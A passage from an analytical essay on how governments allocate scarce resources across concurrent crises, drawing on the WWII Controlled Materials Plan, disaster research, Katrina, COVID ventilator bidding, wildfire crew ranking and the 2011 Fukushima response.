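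Agencies inflated their requests instead, because they expected the Board to cut them. In the table, they asked for 27 percent more carbon steel than the estimated supply. Alonso and colleagues' model predicts this exaggeration when people report to a headquarters that will discount what they say. Inflated requests did less harm than inflated ratings, because a request created no right to any metal until the Board had approved it. But the Board's staff had to spend time checking requests, and one office got around the limit for a while. Landon-Lane and Rockoff report that the office handling aluminum parts for aircraft overstated its needs and, for two quarters, didn't cut its production plans when it received less than it had claimed.

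Under the plan, the Board decided how much metal each agency got, but the agencies decided which programs to shrink, and the firms decided how to divide their metal among suppliers. Landon-Lane and Rockoff therefore call it a retreat from detailed planning. It was delegation, since the Board could still change an agency's allotment. The plan worked partly because the Board had to compare only a few agencies instead of thousands of plants.

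The quota system worked less well for parts. A shipbuilder with enough steel could still lack valves. Valves, motors and bearings were still allocated under the old ratings, and a manufacturer with too many top-rated orders filled them by date. The Navy might get electrical equipment for ships that would not be launched for another year while the Army waited for something urgent. The Board was already scheduling the production and delivery of a few scarce parts, such as jewel bearings, and in February 1943 it began scheduling others. It also tried to trace parts through every subcontractor to the finished weapon, but simplified this in 1944 because the paperwork had become unworkable.

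### Czars and a referee

Congress and the press often wanted to put one man in charge of whatever was scarcest. This was especially popular for rubber, because Japan had cut off more than 90 percent of American crude rubber imports. In July 1942 Congress passed a bill for a separate rubber agency whose orders for materials would come before all others. Roosevelt vetoed it and instead put a rubber director, William Jeffers, inside the War Production Board. Jeffers controlled rubber but not the steel and parts that rubber plants needed.

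Jeffers, the rubber director, wanted parts that the Navy needed for escort vessels and the Army needed for aviation fuel. Time reported that he had to get along with 43.6 percent of what he wanted. Under the bill that Roosevelt vetoed, he could have taken all of it, leaving the Navy with fewer escort vessels to use against submarines. A commander for each crisis can settle arguments within it, but if oil and food had also had commanders with first claim on steel, somebody would still have had to choose among rubber, oil and food. This is Hamilton's problem of two equals with the same power, and it is likely to recur whenever a government appoints a separate czar for each of several overlapping crises.

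Nelson had the formal authority to make that choice, but he found it hard to use. The War Department challenged it almost from the start, and agencies that disliked a decision took their complaints to Congress or the newspapers. His own organization was divided too. Eberstadt controlled materials while Charles Wilson, the president of General Electric, controlled production, and both depended on the same industry divisions. Nelson forced Eberstadt out in February 1943, before the Controlled Materials Plan had started.

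On May 27, 1943, Roosevelt created the Office of War Mobilization above the Board and all the other home-front agencies. Its director was James Byrnes, who since October had been settling disputes about prices and wages from the White House with a handful of assistants. *Coordinating the War Agencies* compares his earlier office to a court of appeal, because Byrnes waited for agencies to disagree and then decided. In the new post, he could also settle disputes over production and supply, and the agencies had to obey.

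Byrnes was the kind of common arbiter that is needed if the argument about ranking is right. He could manage with few staff because most decisions never reached him, which also meant that he heard about problems late. A Senate subcommittee complained that his stabilization office took "curative rather than preventive action". Staff in a small office can also forget whom to consult. Chester Davis, who was responsible for the country's food program, learned from the radio that the government would subsidize food to lower its price, and he resigned that June.

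Labor remained the most disorganized resource. The War Production Board and the War Manpower Commission both claimed the right to decide which industries should get workers first. The Army and Navy claimed the right to decide how many men they would take, and Congress protected farm workers by law. In September 1943 Byrnes's office ordered special procedures for assigning workers in crowded areas of the West Coast, and officials later extended them to other places.

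Britain went further in rationing labor. Its manpower budgets divided workers among the armed forces and the main industries, much as the Controlled Materials Plan divided steel. A committee of ministers under the Lord President settled many home-front disputes without taking them to the War Cabinet, so its members had political authority that Nelson lacked. In Germany, rival offices controlled different parts of arms production early in the war. Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in 1942, gradually brought most of it under his ministry. Output rose sharply under him, but historians dispute how much credit he deserves, since he took over in the middle of a buildup and inherited factories that others had begun. Eberstadt's plan may also have benefited from earlier work of this kind.

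### How much did the plan achieve?

In constant 1943 prices, American munitions output rose from $8.5 billion in 1941 to $31.6 billion in 1942 and $56.4 billion in 1943. In 1951, the journalist Eliot Janeway gave the Controlled Materials Plan much of the credit, and most historians followed him. Rockoff had once done so too, but he and Landon-Lane challenged that view using monthly figures, which show that munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak by July 1943, when the plan became compulsory.

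They also looked for months in which the trend in total munitions output changed. Growth sped up in January 1942, just after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and output started to fall after December 1943, but they found no acceleration in between. In another test, which accounted for the number of unemployed workers still available, monthly growth was about 1.2 percentage points higher after the plan began, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could easily have been zero.

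Shortages of the controlled metals had eased by then. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminum production in October, then both declined because orders fell. The table shows that agencies passed on less copper and aluminum to their contractors than the country could supply. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think output rose mainly because new factories, which took time to build, came into use, and because high profits and wages drew in firms and workers, as in a gold rush.

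Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt that the plan helped as soon as the Board announced it, since few people trusted the Board at the time and firms that expected rationing had a reason to hoard. They also doubt that it prevented a later collapse, because they see no reason why factories that were already running well would have slowed down without it.

Their evidence is strong against the claim that the plan caused the boom, but we can learn less from it about central ranking in general. The cuts that followed the feasibility dispute came before the plan and probably helped relieve the shortages it was meant to cure. Total munitions output is also a poor measure of triage, because the index counts a million dollars' worth of surplus shells the same as a million dollars' worth of landing craft needed for an invasion next month. A plan that got the landing craft delivered on time could have been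 valuable without raising the total.

Even total war output is uncertain. Kuznets estimated that in the first half of 1943 war industries were only about 75 percent as efficient as comparable peacetime industries had been in 1939. His adjustment for this reduces gross war output in 1943 from $81.3 billion to $48.2 billion. The adjustment affects growth less, as his adjusted figure still rose 68 percent from 1942 to 1943, compared with 78 percent for the Board's munitions figure. The economic historian Robert Higgs has seriously questioned using wartime prices to add up civilian output, which makes it hard to say how much the public gave up.

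Productivity improved as the war went on. Output per worker in munitions rose by about 27 percent between September 1942 and September 1943. In the Maritime Commission's shipyards, it rose by about 12 percent from when the plan became compulsory to the peak of production. Landon-Lane and Rockoff treat that 12 percent as the most the plan could have contributed there, but attribute most of it to long production runs, in which workers improved by building the same ship repeatedly.

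### Without a common enemy

The Budget Bureau's historians thought that after Pearl Harbor the United States had a national purpose as clear as any in history. Supply officers still fought bitterly over steel, but they could argue about whether a destroyer or a number of tanks would do more to win the war, and the Joint Chiefs could settle the question. Officials facing a flood and an epidemic have no single goal like this by which to compare the two. Someone must decide how many ruined homes matter as much as a death, and people who agree on all the facts may disagree about that.

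Fixed quantities can still be useful without a shared goal. In the earlier example of three regions sharing thirty generators, the depot could give seventeen to the Coast, eight to the Valley and five to the Hills, and let each region choose its own sites. Once the shares were fixed, no region would gain by calling every site urgent. But the regions would have strong reasons to exaggerate their needs before then, and whoever set the shares would be making the political choice.

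It also matters who is represented when officials set each claimant's share. In early 1942 each claimant on the War Production Board's committee tried to keep the others' shares small, and officials sometimes met military demands at the expense of equally good claims for railroads, workers' housing and mines. A new crisis may have no agency to represent it.

A quota system is slow to build. The Controlled Materials Plan became compulsory eight months after it was announced, and Eberstadt's papers suggest that a shortage of qualified people caused much of the delay. The war lasted long enough to build such a system, and its planners could work quarter by quarter, but a hospital with two days of fuel needs a quota that officials have already worked out and practiced. Steel is also easy to count and divide, unlike the skilled teams that FEMA ran out of in 2017.

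The war had a clear end, which gave officials an obvious time to lift the controls. Overlapping crises may not have one, so a quota needs some other limit to avoid adding to the ratchet effect. A rule could end the quota when supply catches up with demand. The Board had no such rule for copper and aluminum, and it kept the Controlled Materials Plan until the end of the war, long after production of both metals had begun to fall for lack of orders.

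## How dispersed responders perform in disasters

The War Production Board had months to build a system for allocating metal, but after an earthquake or a tornado, people have to start digging within minutes, before any official knows what has happened. Sociologists have studied these first hours since the middle of the twentieth century, and many came to doubt that somebody has to take command.

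Enrico Quarantelli and Russell Dynes, two founders of the Disaster Research Center, did much of the early work. Quarantelli (1993), in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*, summarized research that included more than 535 field studies by the center. He reported that victims very rarely panic. Panic requires a sudden threat in a confined space, an escape route that still seems open and nobody nearby who can help. These conditions are more typical of a nightclub fire than of a flood. Survivors usually start searching before the danger is over and carry out more than 90 percent of rescues. Crime normally falls. A later review, *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities* (2008), also rejected the popular beliefs about panic and looting, though it acknowledged serious gaps in the research.

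Quarantelli blamed most of the problems on the organizations that come to help. Their chains of command seldom break down. When senior officials are out of reach, junior ones make decisions they normally wouldn't. Nobody disputes the fire department's right to fight fires, but organizations do quarrel over new tasks, such as listing the missing, and over traditional local tasks that outsiders try to take on, such as setting up roadblocks. Information also gets lost within organizations, as when an emergency room's head nurse learns something that the hospital's managers need to know but never hear.

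He thought military-style command was the wrong remedy. "Coordination cannot be imposed," he wrote. "It has to be created." Some organizations think coordinating means telling others what they are about to do, while others think it means letting one agency decide. Few communities settle on a definition before a disaster, so each side may later accuse the other of breaking their agreement to coordinate. Sometimes the person who connects the responders has no official role. Petrescu-Prahova's *Emergent Coordinators* describes people who take on that work because they happen to be there.

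This is good evidence for letting people on the spot act without permission, but not for doing without organizations. Neighbors can pull someone from a collapsed house, but they can't perform surgery or restore electricity. Quarantelli thought only organizations could issue warnings, set a community's priorities or fit outside help into the local response. He also found that crowds of volunteers often hinder more than they help, because regular staff have to stop work to organize them.

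The findings mostly concern disasters that disrupt one community, and Quarantelli considered larger catastrophes a different kind of event. He also noticed that key officials work until they are exhausted and rarely write anything down at the height of a crisis, so their replacements don't know what they knew. Overlapping crises would probably make this problem worse.

### The boats of Lower Manhattan

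On September 11, 2001, after hijacked planes hit the World Trade Center, the authorities stopped the trains and closed the bridges and tunnels out of Lower Manhattan. People who fled south soon reached the water. Ferries that had just dropped off commuters turned back for them, and tugs, tour boats and fishing boats joined in. According to Mulvaney, writing for the History channel, about 800 mariners on at least 150 vessels took part in the boatlift. They had already been working for nearly two hours when the Coast Guard called for "all available boats" at 10:45.

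Nobody counted the passengers evacuated by boat on 9/11. The University of Delaware's *On 9/11, America's Dunkirk* (2016), an article about research by James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, puts the number at half a million in nine hours. *Catastrophe In The Heart Of The Sea* (Spilman, 2016), a review of their book, estimates 300,000 to 500,000, while PortSide NewYork's *9/11 Maritime Response* reports that the Coast Guard later settled on 750,000. Even the lowest estimate is close to the 340,000 soldiers rescued by ship from Dunkirk over nine days in 1940. If 150 vessels carried half a million people in nine hours, each moved an average of about 370 an hour, so large ferries with regular crews presumably carried most of the passengers.

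There was no plan for this. Spilman notes that the closest thing the Coast Guard had on file was an emergency plan for a sailing festival the year before. The city had to abandon its emergency operations center at 7 World Trade Center, which collapsed that afternoon. *Strength of a City*, an SSRC essay by disaster researchers, observes that the response still continued without interruption.

Accounts differ on how much of the 9/11 boatlift the Coast Guard directed. A study quoted in Global Dashboard's *Disaster behaviour (2)* (2007) found that no organization or official was in complete charge of the evacuation. The Maritime Executive's *24 Years After 9/11, Mariners Remember World's Biggest Emergency Boatlift* credits Coast Guard units under Lieutenant Mike Day with organizing more than 100 of the volunteer boats and five Coast Guard cutters. Both accounts can be true, because boat crews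 began the evacuation on their own and the Coast Guard then chose to support them rather than take over.

The boatlift met most of the conditions for a polycentric system. Each captain had authority over his own vessel, several could serve the same pier, and the Coast Guard could settle conflicts. The captains also shared an old rule that a mariner helps anyone in distress. Kendra and Wachtendorf add that the crews knew one another and the harbor well, knowledge that strangers with boats would have lacked.

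But the evacuation hardly tested whether responders could rank competing needs, because all the boats had much the same job and no second disaster in the harbor needed them. If a chemical plant in New Jersey had caught fire that morning, each captain could still have chosen where to go, but somebody would have needed to notice if too many chose Manhattan.

### Katrina and Sandy

Hurricane Katrina hit the Gulf Coast in August 2005, and broken levees flooded about 80 percent of New Orleans. Advocates of decentralization contrast FEMA's notoriously slow response with that of the Coast Guard, which rescued more than 24,000 people in two weeks, according to the Mercatus Center's *Best Responders*. Coast Guard helicopter crews began rescues without waiting for any other agency's approval.

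Advocates also cite Wal-Mart. Horwitz (2009), in *Wal-Mart to the Rescue*, reports that the retail chain delivered truckloads of supplies, including free prescription drugs, almost as soon as the storm had passed, while government relief took days or weeks. He attributes this to private ownership and the price system, which he thinks give firms better information and stronger reasons to act.

Sobel and Leeson (2006), in *Government's response to Hurricane Katrina*, offer six explanations for the government's failure. One is that officials were too cautious because they are usually blamed more for causing harm than for failing to act. Others include the use of disaster aid to win votes and the difficulty of getting accurate information about what people need. They also describe a "tragedy of the anti-commons", in which so many layers of government must agree that nobody can act. That problem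 comes from too many vetoes rather than too few centers.

The Coast Guard and Wal-Mart both responded well to Katrina, and both delegated decisions, but neither is a clear case of polycentric response. The Coast Guard is a military service with a national chain of command. Wal-Mart ran its relief from headquarters, and ABC News' *What Can Wal-Mart Teach FEMA About Disaster Response?* (2005) describes a single center in Arkansas that tracked damage and dispatched trucks when Hurricane Rita struck a month after Katrina. But Wal-Mart's chief executive also told managers to expect to make decisions above their level, and a manager in Mississippi used a bulldozer to salvage goods from her ruined store and gave them away. Prices explain why Wal-Mart had good warehouses and trucks, but she can't have relied on prices to decide who should get free supplies.

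Selection also biases the comparison. Suppose FEMA and twenty other organizations each have a 20 percent chance of doing well. The chance that at least two of the twenty do well is about 93 percent, so a writer looking for two that outperformed FEMA would almost always find them, even if FEMA were no worse than the rest. Several of these writers also already favored decentralization. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, published *Best Responders*, and its program named after Hayek carries Horwitz's *Making Hurricane Response More Effective*. In another article, Sobel and Leeson claim that centralized political decision-making "by its very nature" can't generate the knowledge that relief requires.

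FEMA's history makes that claim hard to accept. After the agency responded poorly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, Congress told it to improve or be abolished. It recovered under a new director, James Lee Witt, and the Hoover Institution describes that recovery as one of the most remarkable in administrative history. By 1997 President Clinton was calling FEMA one of the most popular agencies in government. The political scientist Patrick Roberts considers those years an exception, but he also points out that FEMA has always been a small coordinating agency without the capacity to govern by command. If he is right about its capacity, FEMA's failure in 2005 is weak evidence against command.

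Some observers thought the responders needed more central direction. Fire Engineering's *Battle-Proven Military Principles for Disaster Leadership* quotes the magazine's editor, Bobby Halton, on rescue teams that sat idle in staging areas and flat-bottomed boats that went unused although the Interior Department had offered them several times. A common decision-maker should be able to prevent such failures to match known resources with known needs.

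Hurricane Sandy flooded hundreds of thousands of homes on the East Coast in October 2012. *Polycentric Orders and Post-Disaster Recovery* concludes that privately provided social services were important to the recovery of an Orthodox Jewish community on the Rockaway Peninsula in New York. Elsewhere in the city, veterans of the Occupy Wall Street protests formed Occupy Sandy, which collected supplies partly through an online wedding registry. *Combining Distributed and Centralized Systems in Disaster Response*, a paper on the group by Brugh, Sorokin and Bar-Yam, credits networks like this with flexibility in fast-changing conditions but considers central organizations better at consistency, continuity and access to resources. This division seems fair, since volunteers could carry meals up the stairs of an apartment tower without power but couldn't repair its flooded boilers.

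### When the local center is missing

Dispersed recovery can work in communities with strong organizations, but such communities are unusual. It does little for people who have neither that kind of network nor money to buy help. About a quarter of households in New Orleans had no car before Katrina, so an evacuation that relied on families driving themselves out was bound to leave many behind. After Sandy, some public housing towers in New York went without heat or electricity for more than two weeks. In such places, neighbors may be willing to help but have little to share, so someone with outside resources has to step in.

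A dispersed response also depends on somebody local still knowing the situation and being able to act on it. Along parts of the Gulf Coast, and later on the coast of Japan, disaster struck the responders as well as the people they served. Katrina flooded police stations and emergency centers, cut off radios and scattered the officials who were supposed to report what they needed. New York, by contrast, lost one important building in 2001, but the rest of its government, the harbor and the harbor crews remained intact.

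Not every surviving authority acted well. *Katrinanomics* (Shughart 2006) describes massive failure at the local, state and federal levels. Officials knew the levees had weaknesses but had not strengthened them, and they failed to put enough emergency supplies in place as the storm approached. Because all three levels failed, people can cite Katrina against whichever level they already distrust.

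The scramble for medical supplies in 2020 was a different kind of failure, because the competing centers were working hard and mostly knew what they needed. In March, President Trump told governors to try to get ventilators and other equipment themselves. States then bid against one another and the federal government for the same goods. New York Governor Andrew Cuomo compared it to bidding on eBay.

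Suppose manufacturers can deliver 1,000 ventilators this month and three states want 600 each. If each state bids more, the price rises and encourages factories to expand, but no more ventilators arrive until they do. In the meantime, the machines go to the states that can pay most or have the best contacts, which may not be the ones with the most dying patients. This time there is a price of the kind Hayek wanted, but it reflects how much states can spend rather than how badly they need ventilators.

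A few states found ways to cooperate. In April, Oregon lent 140 ventilators to New York, whose epidemic was far worse than Oregon's. Like other mutual aid, the loan depended on the two states not being in trouble at the same time. In May, seven northeastern states agreed to buy supplies together, but New York had passed its first peak by then. Defenders of polycentric government can fairly say that the states bidding against one another lacked shared rules, but it would be wrong to count every success among independent responders as polycentric and dismiss every failure as fragmentation.

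International comparisons of pandemic responses have mixed results. Behnke (2024), in *Coping With Turbulence and Safeguarding Against Authoritarianism*, cites evidence that centralized systems react faster in crises, but she argues that coordinated local decisions make a country more resilient and protect it better against authoritarianism. Her example is Germany, where the heads of the state governments coordinated the response through their existing conference. She chose it as a likely place to find polycentric government. German states have strong powers, long-established joint bodies and a habit of cooperation, so the example may not carry over to the more antagonistic federalism of the United States. Behnke also warns against judging countries by deaths alone, since the pandemic also affected their economies, social cohesion and trust in government. On this evidence, centralized systems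 respond faster at first, but nobody has shown that they do better over a long crisis.

### A commander for each event

The Incident Command System is a compromise between central and dispersed control. Boersma and Wolbers (2021), in *Foundations of Responsive Crisis Management*, trace it to California in the 1970s, where agencies had trouble working together on many wildfires. A project called FIRESCOPE designed a common way to organize the agencies. The United States later adopted the system for all kinds of emergencies, from house fires to hurricanes.

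Each event has its own incident commander. Officers for safety, public information and liaison with other organizations report directly to her. So do the chiefs of up to four sections:

- Operations carries out the work.
- Planning collects information and prepares the next steps.
- Logistics obtains supplies and services.
- Finance and administration tracks costs and contracts.

The commander fills only the positions she needs, so one officer may do everything at a small fire. As the event grows, she adds people, and she may hand over command to someone more experienced. Everyone has one supervisor, and each supervisor directs only a few people, ideally about five. If each supervisor directs five, the three levels below the commander hold 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 people, and a fourth brings the total to 780.

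When an event crosses a boundary, agencies can form a unified command. Their representatives agree on common objectives, and one operations chief then directs the crews. The representatives may still disagree about the objectives, but they don't give rival orders in the field, which limits the damage Hamilton expected from two leaders with equal power.

When crises are concurrent, the main benefit is probably the shared vocabulary. A logistics chief from Oregon can start work at a fire in Georgia because the job has the same name and duties there. This makes it easier to move people between events and makes a common reserve more valuable.

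Boersma and Wolbers report that the system varies widely from place to place, despite its uniform official description, and some responders regard it as little more than complicated charts and forms. Several police agencies complain that top-down command conflicts with the discretion officers normally have on the street. Several studies found that the system works best when only a few organizations take part and their staff are well trained and experienced. It can help newcomers join a long operation, but it causes trouble when responders stick to routines that no longer fit the situation. These findings suggest that it suits fire departments better than the neighbors and volunteers who do most of the early rescuing.

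### Ranking the wildfires

One commander for each event still leaves nobody to choose between events, so the national wildfire system adds a separate procedure for this. It works in stages:

1. The local agency attacks the fire with its own crews and those of its neighbors.
2. If they are not enough, the incident commander orders more through a local dispatch office.
3. A regional coordination center looks for crews elsewhere in its part of the country. There are ten such regions.
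4. If the region has none to spare, the order goes to the national coordination center in Boise, Idaho, which looks in other regions.
5. When there are too few crews for all the orders, the National Multi-Agency Coordinating Group sets priorities among regions and major fires. Its members represent federal land agencies, the states and other fire services. Regional groups rank the fires in their own areas.

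Most fires never get past the first stage, so the national group does not have to approve every truck. It publishes a preparedness level from 1 to 5, which shows how stretched the country's crews are. At the upper levels, agencies can hold back crews for new fires and ask for soldiers or foreign firefighters.

In a hypothetical case, three commanders ask for 50 crews and the country has 30 available. The national group puts threats to life first, then weighs the homes, public works and land at risk.

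| Fire | What it threatens | Crews requested | Crews sent | What the commander does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | A town of 8,000 people | 20 | 18 | Defends the town and clears a line around the fire |
| East | A reservoir and a power line | 15 | 9 | Protects both and lets the far side burn |
| South | Remote forest | 15 | 3 | Watches the fire and protects a few cabins |

The national group sets only the quantities, as the center did under the Controlled Materials Plan, and doesn't tell the commander in the East where to put her crews. But the crews belong to many agencies, including states that can keep their own at home, so the national group coordinates many crews it doesn't own.

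The conditional view recommends this arrangement for unrelated emergencies that draw on the same scarce resource, but it has weaknesses. Commanders have a reason to ask for more than they need, and crews may take a day or longer to arrive. A low-ranked fire can also grow before it gets crews, as the one in the South might if the wind changed, so the group must keep revising its list.

Wildfires also suit such a system unusually well. They happen every year, so agencies get regular practice, and a state that refuses to lend crews this summer may need to borrow some next summer. Most fires need the same kinds of crews and aircraft, and comparing one fire with another is much easier than comparing a fire with an epidemic or a cyberattack.

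The federal government has begun to centralize another part of the system. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the departments of the Interior and Agriculture to consolidate their wildfire programs as far as the law allowed. In January 2026 Interior began to combine its own bureaus' programs in a new U.S. Wildland Fire Service. This did not include the Forest Service, the largest federal employer of firefighters, which belongs to Agriculture. Congress declined to fund a full merger for 2026.

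Supporters expect a single service to reduce duplication and give firefighters the same rules and pay. Opponents fear disruption during the fire season and worry about separating firefighters from the people who manage the land, since thinning forests and deliberately burning undergrowth can prevent worse fires later. The agencies already had a common procedure for ranking fires, so neither side's case is really about who should do that. Even a complete federal merger would leave state and local crews with their own employers, so somebody would still have to coordinate them.

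The new service is too young to judge reliably. A useful test would compare how long orders for crews take to fill, and how many go unfilled, with earlier periods at the same preparedness level. The area burned in its first season would be a poor measure because it depends so much on the weather.

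## Japan in March 2011: earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident

In Japan in March 2011, each disaster caused the next, whereas the fires that American agencies rank mostly affect one another only by needing the same crews. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake caused a tsunami that flooded the northeast coast. Together they knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three reactors melted down. More than 18,000 people died or went missing, nearly all because of the tsunami. At the peak, about 470,000 people were living away from home, and the nuclear accident eventually displaced about 160,000.

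A reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, so pumps must keep it covered with water. The earthquake cut the plant's outside power lines, and the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators.

| Date | At the plant | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| March 11 | The earthquake strikes at 14:46. Within an hour the tsunami arrives, and five of the six reactors lose their main power supply. | The government declares a nuclear emergency at 19:03 and later orders everyone within 3 km to leave. |
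| March 12 | Workers vent Unit 1. Its building explodes at 15:36. Seawater injection starts in the evening. | Prime Minister Naoto Kan visits the plant. The evacuation zone grows to 10 km, then 20 km. |
| March 13 | Unit 3 goes without water for more than six hours. | Prefectures in western Japan agree to adopt stricken ones. |
| March 14 | The Unit 3 building explodes. Unit 2 loses its cooling. | The armed forces set up a joint command for disaster relief. |
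| March 15 | An explosion wrecks the Unit 4 building. Unit 2 releases a great deal of radioactive material. | Kan sets up a joint headquarters inside the utility's offices. People between 20 and 30 km away must stay indoors. |

Most of the evidence about the response comes from three inquiries. Kan's cabinet appointed the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, which published its conclusions in *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012). The Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed the Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, the country's first inquiry empowered by the legislature. A private foundation sponsored the third. *Lessons From Fukushima* (Lukner and Sakaki, 2013) compares all three with a fourth inquiry by the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

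### How the disasters interfered

Damaged and crowded roads slowed the generator trucks that TEPCO sent to the plant. Workers had almost connected one on March 12 when the explosion at Unit 1 damaged the cable. The accident then hampered tsunami relief, because search parties had to leave the evacuation zone and did not return in force until April. Four of the six hospitals meant to treat radiation cases were also inside the zone.

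The government's plan depended on an off-site center about five kilometers from the plant, where national and local officials would direct the response together. But the center had lost power and had no filters to keep out radioactive particles. The plan also called for the prime minister to delegate some of his authority to the head of the local headquarters there. Staff at the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, the regulator, missed their chance to ask Prime Minister Kan to delegate it, and did not pursue the matter when the local headquarters repeatedly inquired. The local headquarters ordered evacuation measures as if it had already been given the authority.

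As a result, more decisions went to Tokyo, where Kan was also responsible for the tsunami relief. The minister in charge of nuclear power asked him to declare an emergency at about 17:42 on March 11. Kan had questions about the reactors and the law that officials couldn't answer, then left for a meeting of party leaders. He issued the declaration 81 minutes after the request. The government's committee thought he should have signed first and asked about details later.

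The private commission, whose findings *Fukushima in review* (2012) summarizes, faulted the government and TEPCO for being unprepared at almost every level for a nuclear accident caused by other disasters. According to Lukner and Sakaki, the government's manuals did not account for several disasters at once, and nobody gave Kan a practical explanation of them before March 15.

### Venting and the visit

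By the first night, steam was building up dangerously inside Unit 1's containment vessel. Venting would keep the vessel from bursting by releasing some of the steam, along with radioactive material. Kan and his minister approved venting at about 1:30 a.m. on March 12, but hours later it had not begun, and TEPCO's representatives in Tokyo could not explain the delay, though the plant's staff knew the reason. Without power, they had to open valves by hand, in the dark and in high radiation, and they were waiting for people nearby to leave.

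Kan flew to the plant that morning to find out for himself. He spent less than an hour there with the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, but was away from his office for more than four hours. Workers went in to open the valves at about nine, after he had left, and the pressure fell that afternoon.

The information was at the plant and the government had already permitted the venting, so a lack of authority did not delay it. The government's committee and the Diet's commission both found that the visit by the head of the national response did not hinder the work, and the private commission also saw no effect on the venting. The government's committee still questioned why he had gone to a dangerous site himself when he could have sent somebody else.

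### The seawater order

When fresh water at Unit 1 ran low, the staff prepared to pump in seawater, which would ruin the reactor but might cool it. Shortly after 18:00 on March 12, Kan learned that his minister had ordered the seawater injection. He asked whether seawater could restart the nuclear chain reaction. The chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body, did not rule it out, so Kan asked for further study. According to the government's committee, several people in the room knew about reactors, but none gave him an appropriate answer.

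Just after 19:00, Ichiro Takekuro, a senior TEPCO official, telephoned Yoshida and insisted that the plant stop injecting seawater while the prime minister's office considered the question. TEPCO's headquarters agreed. Yoshida had already started and thought it vital to continue, so he pretended to comply and kept the pumps running. Lukner and Sakaki explain that Kan did not know the injection had begun, although some newspapers later reported that he had ordered the halt. He approved the injection later that evening.

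Yoshida had the best information and TEPCO had the authority to operate its reactor, but its executives gave up that authority as soon as they sensed doubt in the prime minister's office. The confusion did no harm only because Yoshida disobeyed. If he had complied, Unit 1 would probably have gone without water for about an hour. Nobody can be sure how much that would have mattered, since TEPCO later found that much of the water fire engines pumped in had leaked into other pipes.

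The private commission admired Yoshida's courage but thought it a bad sign that a manager had to ignore his headquarters. His staff also mistakenly shut down one cooling system at Unit 3 before they had another ready, which caused the gap in cooling of more than six hours on March 13. At Fukushima Daini, a sister plant a few miles south, the staff checked that each replacement worked before they switched. Daini still had outside power, which made the work easier, but the government's committee thought the response at Daiichi inappropriate even allowing for that. So the case supports letting the people at a plant run it only if they have trained for the emergency and someone outside can question their decisions.

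### Evacuation without the forecasts

Fukushima Prefecture ordered the first evacuation, within 2 km of the plant, on the evening of March 11. About half an hour later the national government extended it to 3 km, then to 10 km early the next morning and to 20 km that evening. The 20 km circle had about 44 times the area of the 3 km circle, and many people had to move more than once.

Officials in the prime minister's office chose these zones without much information. On March 12 they also ordered people within 10 km of Fukushima Daini to leave, because they feared an explosion like the one at Daiichi. They had not checked the state of Daini's reactors, which were comparatively stable. Less than an hour later, the 20 km zone around Daiichi covered the same people, except those in a small part of one town.

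The government had a computer system, SPEEDI, that predicted where radioactive material would go. It had cost about 12 billion yen over three decades. SPEEDI normally used measurements of what a plant was releasing, but the system that supplied them had failed. It could still use weather data to show the likely direction of the fallout, and its operators produced such forecasts, but the agencies involved assumed that these were useless for evacuation. Nobody had settled who should use or publish the forecasts if the off-site center failed. The public did not see one until well over a week after the accident, by which time some residents had fled into areas with relatively high radiation.

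The inquiries disagree about how useful the radiation forecasts could have been. The Diet's commission thought forecasts made without release data were too inaccurate to guide an evacuation. The government's committee thought they could have helped towns choose a better time or direction to leave, and the private commission also thought the prime minister's office could have used them. The repeated extensions of the evacuation zone were chaotic, but the private commission acknowledged that they may have spared most residents from exposure.

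Moving people was dangerous too. Rescuers were long delayed in reaching the bedridden patients of Futaba Hospital, inside the zone. They took some of them to a distant high school gymnasium, and dozens of patients died. The government's committee blamed poor communications between the armed forces and others, and poor coordination within the prefecture's emergency center, where officials had kept to their usual departments. By March 2020 the prefecture had counted about 2,300 deaths from indirect causes, such as the strain of evacuation.

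Miharu, a town farther inland, did better by acting alone. Iodine tablets can protect the thyroid gland if people take them in time, but the plan left the decision to use them to the national government. The Nuclear Safety Commission had recommended tablets for people with high contamination readings, but an official at the emergency center who received its fax never passed it on. Miharu's officials handed out tablets on March 15, with pharmacists supervising. The prefecture told them to stop and take the tablets back because no national order had come, but they refused. The government's committee declined to call Miharu's action inappropriate just because it lacked national approval, and suggested reconsidering the rule.

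Central approval also slowed the release of information. On March 12, a regulator mentioned a possible meltdown without warning the prime minister's office. His agency and TEPCO then began to clear their announcements with that office. Some announcements came out late, and some of the agency's spokesmen avoided the word "meltdown".

### The headquarters inside TEPCO

TEPCO's Tokyo headquarters had a videoconference link to the plant. Hardly anyone at the regulator's emergency center knew about it, and the government didn't install a terminal there or send officials to TEPCO to watch. Reports arrived at the crisis center in the basement of Kan's residence, but he and his advisers made many decisions on the fifth floor.

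Early on March 15, TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, called ministers about moving workers out of the plant, and they understood him to mean all the workers. Kan summoned Shimizu, then went to TEPCO's head office before dawn. He set up a joint headquarters there and demanded that the company stay at the plant. Most of the workers left for Daini that morning after a loud noise and a drop in pressure at Unit 2, but about 70 stayed at Daiichi.

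TEPCO has always denied that it meant to abandon the plant. Lukner and Sakaki report that the Diet's commission believed TEPCO and blamed Shimizu for being unclear, while the government's committee and the private inquiry could not tell what he had intended. Scientific American's *Chaos among Officials Bedeviled Japan During 2011 Tsunami Disaster* reports that the private inquiry gave Kan much more credit for his demand. Yoichi Funabashi, the head of the foundation behind the inquiry, thought the demand had saved Japan.

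The joint headquarters brought officials with authority to where the information was, which greatly improved the flow of information to the government. But it also led TEPCO's managers, who already tended to wait for the government's wishes, to take even less responsibility. The government's committee pointed out that a utility with its head office outside Tokyo could not have hosted a joint headquarters, and it wanted the same information brought to government offices. A videoconference terminal could probably have provided much of the benefit four days earlier.

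### Did Kan help or harm?

The inquiries agree on many facts, but they judge the intervention by Kan's office differently.

| Inquiry | The intervention as a whole | The joint headquarters |
|---|---|---|
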